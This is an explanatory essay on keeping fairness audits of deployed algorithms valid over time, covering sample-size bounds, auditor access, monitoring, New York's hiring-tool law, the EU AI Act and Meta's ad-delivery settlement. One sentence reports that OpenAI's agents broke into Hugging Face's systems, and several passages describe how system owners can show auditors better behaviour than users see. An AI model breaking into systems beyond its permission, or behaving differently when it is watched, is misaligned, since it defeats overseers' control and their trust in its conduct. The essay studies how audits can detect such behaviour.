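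Most types of model have infinitely many versions, so the auditor can't count them. Ajarra and Basu instead measure how many different ways the set can treat the two groups. Take three applicants, two from group A and one from group B. There are eight possible patterns of passes and rejections, but they produce only five different gaps, because some patterns favor the same group by the same amount. The paper's measure, the SP dimension, is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count, which in this example is about 2.3. The main theorem says that the number of samples an auditor needs is at least proportional to

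SP dimension ÷ ε²

A number larger by a logarithmic factor is enough. The sample must also contain plenty of people from both groups. If only 10% of the sample comes from group B, the upper bound is 2.8 times as high as for an even split.

An owner that wants more freedom to update its system must supply more evidence. If the set of allowed updates is unlimited in complexity, no number of samples is enough, so an auditor can't certify a system whose owner reserves the right to switch to anything.

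Ajarra and Basu tested the method on data about criminal defendants and students. The original model was a simple regression, and the owner might replace it with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points for defendants and 0.8 points for students, both above the paper's tolerance of 0.5. Ajarra and Basu also checked only a random selection of the possible replacements, which might not include the one a real owner would choose. When the owner has a specific replacement ready, the auditor can run it on stored applications.

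### How long a certification lasts

A certification of this kind can remain valid after an update, but it lapses if the owner adopts a model outside the declared set. It also lapses if different people begin to apply, as in the rival-firm case, because the samples describe only the population they came from.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) examined this problem in systems that may decline to answer when they are unsure. In one test, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, and the system's precision fell to 75%. Adjusting for the exact new mix restored precision to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. The problem was worse when the correct answers changed but the inputs looked the same, because the change could not be detected from the inputs. Monitoring reacted too slowly to protect people the system had already served.

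Ajarra and Basu suggest that their method could suit large language models, which developers update often. That seems optimistic for an employer that rents a model, because the employer doesn't know what the vendor will switch to. Facchini argues that accountability normally assumes that whoever has to explain a system also controls it, which isn't true when the model is rented. One of Facchini's remedies is to audit many models of the same kind. The models all favored elite founders, but by different amounts, so an auditor could make a fairly durable claim about the direction of the bias, but not about its size in next year's model.

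Another remedy, proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is for auditors to state the assumptions behind a finding and have it lapse automatically when one of them fails. For the hiring screener, an auditor might report that version 3, with a passing score of 60, passed 45% of group A and 43% of group B between January and March, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points on the gap. The finding would lapse if the employer changed the version, the passing score or the software that prepares the inputs, or if the mix of applicants shifted by more than a stated amount.

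### What each level of access can support

| What the auditor can see | Claims it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | Whether the reported figures show a gap | Whether the figures are complete and correct |
| Answers to queries | How the system treats cases the auditor chooses, such as paired résumés | Whether real applicants get the same treatment |
| Decision logs | Actual selection rates, by group, version and month | Whether the logs are complete, and how the system would treat other people |
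| Training data and methods | Likely sources of bias, such as a biased target | How the finished model behaves |
| The model itself | Whether the tested version is the one in use, and how it would treat stored applicants | Why the developers made their choices |

Even summaries can be strong evidence when they show a problem. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a tax agency's fraud-detection algorithm in 2021 using only tables of its past decisions. The analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. A summary that shows no problem is less convincing if the system's owner prepared it and nobody else can check it.

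Individual records let the auditor calculate the figures independently, but a small sample can mislead. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicted whether people released from prison in Georgia would reoffend and that had a 7-point gap between Black and white people. With 1,000 records, more than 10% of the audits pointed to the wrong group, and with 500 records, 25% did. If the records lacked an important input, querying the model with them could also mislead. Full tables with a little random noise added for privacy were usually more reliable than small sets of individual records. They could help where EU law prevents an operator from handing over sensitive data, though the auditor would have to trust the operator's counts.

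Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to query the finished model, because the same training data or methods can produce models that behave very differently. Training methods can still explain a problem. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. An auditor who saw that weighting could have asked the company to justify it.

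More queries often improve an auditor's estimate of a gap more than access to the model's internals does. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained simulated auditors to estimate the gaps of small artificial models. Unless the auditor's own software was very small, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. A gap is a difference between two average outputs, so the outputs already contain most of the necessary information. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that access to scores can also reduce the number of queries a sequential test needs.

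### When the auditor sees better behavior than users do

Cen and Alur also favor queries because people can misreport how they would judge a candidate, while a system's answers, in Cen and Alur's view, are certain to match its behavior in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the system that applicants actually face. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators usually announce audits, and that an owner may make a system behave better for an auditor than for its users. They mention two research collaborations with Meta in which discrepancies were found, though a discrepancy alone doesn't prove intent to deceive.

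One proposed defense against audit manipulation is for the auditor to collect cases for which it already knows the right answer. The auditor then checks whether the gap between groups is small and whether the system's error on those cases is below a limit, τ. If the answers look fair but are implausibly inaccurate, the auditor has reason to suspect that they don't come from the system in ordinary use.

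Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check fails if the owner knows what the auditor expects, so a public dataset offers no protection. With private cases, the auditor can limit, but not eliminate, the unfairness the owner can hide. A strict limit τ may flag an honest owner whose model is mediocre, while a loose one lets more deception through. The method also depends on accurate labels. If the auditor's cases come from biased performance reviews, an honest and fair system might look suspicious.

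Access to the model's internals helps much more with detecting manipulated answers than with measuring a gap. Goyal and colleagues also trained simulated auditors to detect this manipulation. Auditors that saw only the decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. When they could see raw scores and all the internal calculations, they scored about 0.7 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who can't get that access can ask applicants what decisions they received and compare those with the system's answers to the same applications.

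### Auditing the monitoring process

An auditor can also examine how the owner monitors the system. For the screener, the auditor might find that the employer checked it every month, investigated each alarm and tested each repair. This finding covers the whole period, whereas a 2-point gap found in March describes only that month. The finding about monitoring is also likely to stay useful for longer, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models.

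The auditor should recalculate the alarms from the raw decisions. In the CUSUM example, the running sum passed the threshold of 10 in the sixth month. If the employer had raised the allowance from 3 points to 5 after seeing the fifth month's figures and then recalculated the chart, the sixth month's sum would have been only 6, too low to trigger an alarm. The new allowance might be sensible, but the auditor needs to know that the employer chose it after the gap began to grow.

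A lack of alarms can also be suspicious. With those settings, a fair screener causes a false alarm once every eight or nine years. A company that monitors 50 separate screeners should therefore see about six false alarms a year, and the chance of seeing none in a year is less than 1%. If its log for the year is empty, the monitors may not be working, or staff may not be recording the alarms.

An auditor may not need to check every alarm. If staff ignored 10 of 100 alarms, an auditor who examined 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10. The auditor has to draw the sample, because the company could otherwise choose its best-documented cases.

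Repairs need particular care, because even a retest on new cases can mislead. In one setting, Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits that compared updated models with the originals and counted only changes of more than 0.5 points. One standard way of calculating the margin of error led to 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones. Another, using the same data and margins of the same width, led to 376 correct and 43 wrong, including 13 false reports of a reduction. With each method, the remaining audits were inconclusive. An owner eager to report progress might prefer the second method, so the auditor should choose the method before seeing the results.

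A careful process can still miss an unfair result, as Amsterdam's did for parents. An auditor who reviews the monitoring should therefore run at least one independent test of the system, using groups and metrics the owner did not choose.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that combine these kinds of evidence. They wrote about safety at companies that build the most advanced AI, but much of the scheme would suit bias audits too.

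| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | A difference between written policy and practice |
| 2 | Months of direct evidence, including a check that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample, or sustained concealment |
| 3 | Continuous access over several years | Very sophisticated deception |
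| 4 | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level 1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. As of January 2026, the top two levels were not yet considered feasible. An employer with one résumé screener is unlikely to pay that much, but its audit would also be much simpler.

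### Evidence an auditor should ask for

For a deployed system that the owner monitors and corrects, the auditor should request:

- every model version, passing score and change to the input software, with the dates of use
- the raw decisions on accepted and rejected applicants, with their groups, scores and any staff overrides
- evidence that the tested version is the one in use, or, for a rented model, the version name returned with each response
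- the monitoring plan as it stood before the audit period, including the metrics, groups, tolerances and alarm thresholds
- every later change to that plan, with its date, its reason and the person who approved it
- every alarm, including those that staff dismissed, and what they found
- the suspected cause of each problem, all the repairs the owner tried, and each group's results on new applicants
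- the smallest gap the monitoring could reliably detect in each group
- complaints from applicants, and the original decisions they concern
- the auditor's total fees from the owner, any other work for it, and any limits on what the auditor may examine or publish

A company may have good reasons to refuse an auditor access, such as privacy law or a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion only if the company refuses without adequate justification, and that the company have a fair way to dispute that conclusion.

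### Who pays the auditor

A company often chooses the auditor it pays, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Auditors the company doesn't hire have more freedom, but *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) points out that they struggle to get information and may face retaliation.

Continuous oversight can worsen an auditor's conflict of interest, because one client may pay the same firm for years. If the firm also gives advice, it may be judging its own work. An auditor who helped choose the alarm threshold in the first year would have a reason to defend it in the second. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) considers it a serious conflict of interest to act as both auditor and consultant.

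One safeguard is to limit how long an auditor can work with the same company. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act sets this limit at ten consecutive years per platform. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

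The main argument against frequent rotation is that experience helps an auditor notice changes. Someone who has examined the screener for five years will remember its original threshold, while a newcomer might accept the current one as normal. Level 3 also depends on engagements lasting several years. A dated record of every change could give a new auditor much of the previous auditor's knowledge, as well as a way to check the previous auditor's conclusions.

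Independence also depends on who sets the limits of the investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and that the only outside investigation of the incident lasted six days. Three researchers worked on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Even an auditor with no financial ties would have had trouble reaching a broad conclusion under those terms.

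### Whether monitoring displaces outside scrutiny

A company that monitors its own system can produce reassuring figures every month, and regulators may come to treat them as a substitute for an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* warns that internal audits depend on the organization's goodwill. Zaccour and colleagues add that a company can appear open by releasing poor data that conceals the disparities its system causes.

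Published work offers some support for this concern. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of AI systems work together and found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. But more than 66% of those audits were only concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence of what researchers design than of what companies do.

The term "continuous auditing" can obscure the difference between auditing and monitoring. *Auditing of AI* (2024) reports a definition by Minkkinen and co-authors in which software automatically checks a system in nearly real time to support auditors. Facchini notes that their proposal places this software inside the organization that runs the system. Unless an outsider can also use the software, the result is close to ordinary monitoring.

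Defenders of monitoring can reply that occasional audits miss too much. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes most AI audits as manual, laborious and one-off, but also describes the methods for continuous auditing as immature. Suppose the screener stops recognizing group B's certificate one month after an annual audit. With 250 applicants a month from group B, it would wrongly reject about 35 additional qualified people each month, or about 385 before the next audit. The CUSUM chart would typically detect the gap in about a month and a half, after about 50 of those rejections.

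Outside audits don't guarantee a correction. Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. An owner that monitors its system can act on a problem immediately, but an outsider may have to persuade the owner, a regulator or a court to act.

These replies make a good case for monitoring, but they don't justify relying on the owner's account of it. Outsiders need access to the decisions behind the figures, as they have for the platform moderation data that FairMon analyzed. Monitoring makes outside scrutiny easier if the employer gives an auditor its raw logs, because the auditor can then recalculate every alarm and look for gaps the employer never measured. An auditor who sees only a monthly chart can't tell whether the screener is fair or the chosen metric fails to detect its bias.

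## When the law requires another audit

An owner whose last audit found no problem has little reason to pay for another, so the timing of the next one often depends on the law. Legislators and courts have used four kinds of trigger for a new audit.

| Trigger | Legal example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | New York City's Local Law 144 | A fault that begins soon after an audit, or too late in the year to affect the average |
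| A change to the system | New assessments under the EU's AI Act | Changes in the people applying, and updates that the owner considers minor |
| A measured change in outcomes | Monitoring under the AI Act | Bias present from the start, and gaps in groups or metrics that nobody tracks |
| A complaint or court order | The Meta and SafeRent settlements | Harm that the people affected can't see |

Most of these rules would have missed the certificate fault in the hiring example. The colleges changed their certificate, but the employer's software stayed the same, so a rule tied to system changes would not have required a new check. Rejected applicants saw only their own results and had no reason to suspect a pattern. The next yearly audit might have been 11 months away. Only an employer already measuring outcomes would have had a reason to investigate within weeks.

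### New York City's yearly audit

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under a rule enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to assess candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

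The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This comparison can miss a gap in whom the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and 500 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 130 from group A and 70 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

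The law sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer doesn't have to stop using a tool whose audit suggests a disparate impact, although other discrimination laws still apply.

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose ten employers contribute equal numbers of applicants from each group. Nine select 45% of both groups, and the tenth selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B. The combined impact ratio is 0.97, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.69.

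Averaging over time has a similar effect. If the certificate problem began three months before the end of the year, group B's selection rate for the year would be 41.5% and its impact ratio 0.92. The yearly ratio would fall below four-fifths only if the problem had lasted about eight months. The department doesn't require recent data either. It only expects an auditor who uses data from a particular period to explain why.

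### What 116 published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the difference doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

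The yearly schedule often failed to produce new evidence. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the others may not have been due yet, since an audit from December 2023 was valid until December 2024. But some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they updated the audit date without testing more recent data. Employers and auditors also tended to post the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. Even when the researchers had both reports, a missing version number could make it impossible to tell whether the results differed because the tool had changed.

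Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law allows when an auditor has too few real applicants. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, and in another the data gave every group the same selection rate.

The larger problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, some people's race or sex was unknown, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants belong to an unknown group, then

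*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

For example, suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to be in group B, and another 50 applicants did not give their race. Group B's true selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. If group A's rate is 45%, the published ratio is 1.00, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.67.

In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns all the missing people to whichever group is being checked. If the missing people were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%. Even without allowing for missing data, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

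### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, an earlier study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. These counts cannot show how many of the rest had broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule another conclusion. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that publishes nothing may have no covered tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance."

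Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but publishing one with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination suit that costs far more.

The city mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of them (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The commissioner also said the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it.

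The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, found in December 2025 that the city's helpline often failed to pass complaints on, so the department could receive few of them even if violations were common. Auditors called the helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

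The Comptroller also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, and the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published none, where the more serious violations may be.

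*Null Compliance* had said the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of the yearly audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so their firm would benefit from stricter enforcement.

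The law's basic duties have not changed since. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the rule that took effect in July 2023, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described the same requirements in August 2026. A local law passed in 2026 requires a New York City Council study of how such tools affect employees, but it doesn't change the required audit.

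Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits could still pool employers' data, and a yearly average could still hide a recent fault.

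### A new assessment when the system changes

The European Union's AI Act requires a new check when a system changes, rather than after a set period. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, such as a hiring screener, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification," which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

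The 2026 amendment postponed these duties for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

For hiring systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. It also decides whether a change is substantial, which is hard to judge without first measuring its effect. A series of small updates could produce a large gap even if none looks substantial compared with the version before it.

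If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This rule resembles Ajarra and Basu's proposal that owners declare which models they may switch to. The rule lets a provider make routine repairs quickly, but how well it protects people depends on how narrowly the provider described the changes. From a promise to retrain the model every month on new applications, an auditor can predict little about how the retrained model will treat group B.

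The Act also gives some owners a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A system already in use when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer with a biased screener from 2026 could therefore delay the new requirements by not improving it, although discrimination law would still apply.

### The duty to monitor after release

A change in the applicants doesn't modify the system, so the EU has to rely on another rule to catch the certificate fault. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life and use the results to check that it still complies. The employer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

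A provider that concludes its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw or disable it. The provider must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify.

In the certificate case, these duties would give the employer and the provider a reason to act before any yearly audit. But the Act doesn't say which fairness metric to use, how often to calculate it or how large a gap is acceptable. A provider that tracked only overall accuracy could report no problems. The employer has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it, but six months may not be enough to compare this year's results with last year's.

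A legal trigger based on measured change would work better with a stated metric, tolerance and deadline. It could also respond to outside conditions. Liu's evidence from Cook County suggests that assessors could time audits to movements in the property market. But a regulator that set one threshold for every employer would repeat the problems of the four-fifths rule. It could instead require each algorithm's owner to set a threshold in advance and let an outside auditor check whether it was reasonable.

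### Colorado's abandoned schedule

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required a business that used a high-risk system for decisions such as hiring or lending to assess the system's impact at deployment, at least once a year, and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The business would also have had to review the system every year for discrimination and, if it found any, tell the state attorney general within 90 days.

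This would have covered a new model sooner than New York's yearly audit, and it would have caught gradual changes that a rule based only on modifications would miss. But the business could do the assessments itself, and nothing required it to check for a gap during the year between reviews, so the certificate fault could still have gone unnoticed for months.

The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. After xAI brought its constitutional challenge, the company, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the law. The judge agreed on April 27 and suspended enforcement, according to *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026). In May the legislature replaced the law with one that relies mainly on disclosure to the people affected and drops the repeated assessments,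 so nobody will learn whether businesses would have done them well.

Other states have also preferred disclosure. From October 2027, a new Connecticut law will require employers to tell applicants when an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision, what data the tool uses and where the data came from. The law, which Cunningham and Witt describe as partly derived from New York's, doesn't require a bias audit, but a court may consider evidence of testing in a discrimination case. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment and requires employers to give notice when they use AI. By June, the state had postponed the detailed rules on how to give that notice.

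Under these laws, the next check largely depends on an applicant complaining. A notice helps, because people can't complain about a tool they don't know about. But an applicant from group B who learns that software rejected them still can't see that it passed 45% of group A and 31% of group B.

### Meta's housing ads under court supervision

A court can require measurements that an individual can't make. The Meta case began when the federal housing department opened a complaint on its own initiative. In 2019 the department charged the company, then called Facebook, with discrimination. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled the same month. It alleged that Meta's software used traits such as race and sex to predict who would find a housing ad relevant, so that the people who saw an ad differed from those the advertiser had made eligible to see it.

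Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, which the Justice Department said was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and agreed not to let them target people by traits the Act protects. The most unusual term required Meta to build a system to correct the delivery of ads while they were running.

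This Variance Reduction System, introduced in January 2023, works roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the makeup of the audience eligible to see an ad, by sex and by race or ethnicity.
2. Once enough people have seen the ad, it estimates the makeup of the actual audience.
3. It compares the two. The difference is the ad's variance.
4. It adjusts how strongly the ad competes for space on different users' screens, then measures the variance again as the ad continues to run.

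Suppose women make up half of an ad's eligible audience but account for 42% of its impressions (the times it appears on a screen). The variance is 8%, because 8% of the impressions would have to go to women instead of men for the audience that saw the ad to match the eligible audience.

The settlement allowed some variance between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that saw it. In January 2023 the parties agreed on what share of ads had to stay within 10% variance and what share within 5%. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to meet these targets in stages, with some of the main ones due by December 31, 2023. Meta reported its results every four months, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checked them. The court could settle disputes over what information Meta had to provide.

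Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed that Meta had met every target from May to August 2024:

| Trait and maximum variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% of ads | 93.7% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
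| Race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

For September to December 2023, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads in the larger category met the 10% limit for race and 58.8% met the 5% limit. These results exceeded Meta's targets by 1.2 and 2.0 percentage points. By the summer of 2024, the margins had grown to 3.7 and 7.2 points.

### What the reviewer could and couldn't verify

Guidehouse recalculated each ad's variance and got the same percentages as Meta. This checked Meta's arithmetic, but it relied on totals for each ad that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse did not have data on individual users from the reporting period, so it built artificial data to test the earlier steps.

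The results for race are less certain than those for sex. Meta doesn't store users' race, so it inferred race using BISG with a 50% threshold, a method that can distort a gap between groups. Guidehouse also found that the variance in the artificial data depended on the threshold. It accepted 50% because researchers and regulators commonly use it, but that doesn't show the threshold was accurate for Meta's users.

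Meta also added random noise to protect users' privacy. If the noise made a group's count negative, Meta set it to zero, which could make the variance look smaller for ads with few impressions. Other impressions were missing because Meta lacked a user's sex or location, and some samples of the eligible audience were smaller than planned. Guidehouse estimated that the small samples and missing impressions together could not have changed the outcome, because Meta had exceeded its targets by more than the largest effect these problems could have had.

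The targets left larger gaps than these technical problems did. In the summer of 2024, about 16% of ads with at least 300 impressions still had a racial variance above 10%, and the targets didn't limit how large that variance could be. The targets also counted ads rather than impressions, so an ad that appeared a million times counted no more than one that appeared 1,500 times. Meta could therefore have met its targets while a few very large ads remained badly skewed.

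The *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* criticized another problem, caused by counting impressions. If an ad appears once to each of 500 men and ten times to each of 50 women, each group has 500 impressions. When half the eligible audience are women, the variance is zero, even though ten times as many men as women have seen the ad.

The evaluation's tests with real ads confirmed that the system reduced variance, which the compliance figures alone could not prove. Advertisers paid for part of the correction because reaching each person cost more.

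### The end of the oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse but no extension or final assessment. Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or give a reviewer the figures needed to check them.

Meta may have kept the system, since it had already paid to build it and the Fair Housing Act still applies. But if it weakened the correction to lower advertisers' costs, outsiders would have no regular report showing the result. They would have to buy ads and compare who saw them, as the external evaluation did. This method can show whether particular ads have skewed audiences, but not what share of all housing ads do.

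### SafeRent's single validation

Renters in Massachusetts sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent Solutions because its score relied on credit history and did not count housing vouchers, which pay much of a tenant's rent. They argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing.

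SafeRent agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers. If it develops a new score for them, a third party acceptable to the renters' side must validate it first. Withdrawing the score stopped its effect at once and required no continuing measurement. But landlords still have to choose tenants and can see applicants' credit and rental histories. As in Amsterdam, any bias in the people making the decisions remains after the model is removed.

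The validation protects renters only against problems that exist when the new score is tested. Suppose the score predicts missed rent accurately for voucher holders in 2027, but a year later the government starts paying a larger share of their rent. They would become less likely to miss payments, and the score would overstate their risk. Under a settlement like Meta's, a later report might reveal the error if the parties had chosen a suitable metric. A single validation done before the change would not reveal it, so a renter might have to sue again.

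### How close Meta came to continuous auditing

Of these arrangements, Meta's came closest to continuous auditing because it combined constant measurement and correction with regular checks by an outsider. The parties also fixed the metrics and targets in advance, so Meta could not choose more flattering ones after seeing its results. Employers in New York have far more freedom, and providers in the EU will set many of their own terms.

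The outside check was still fairly slow. Meta sent its report for May to August 2024 at the end of September, and Guidehouse published its findings at the end of October. If an employer followed the same timetable, a certificate fault that began on May 1 would not appear in an independent report for six months. At 35 a month, about 210 applicants would be wrongly rejected in that time. That is fewer than the 385 or so whom a yearly audit could miss, but many more than the 50 or so who would be rejected before a CUSUM alarm. Frequent outside reports can show whether the owner's monitoring works, but they can't replace it.

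Getting the system running also took a federal investigation, a lawsuit and nearly four years from the housing department's charge. Few employers will face a case that large. Guidehouse's role was also narrow. It verified the agreed figures and was not asked to search for other kinds of bias. Meta had proposed the firm, and the Justice Department consented.

Meta's correction steers ads toward the makeup of the eligible audience. An American employer that adjusted applicants' screening results in the same way would probably violate Title VII's ban on changing test scores by race. The reporting is easier to copy. A city or court could require an employer to calculate its selection rates every month, investigate any gap above a preset tolerance, and give an outsider the raw decisions every four months. This would not oblige the employer to equalize the rates, and in the certificate case it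 would lead to a repair that applies the same rule to every applicant.
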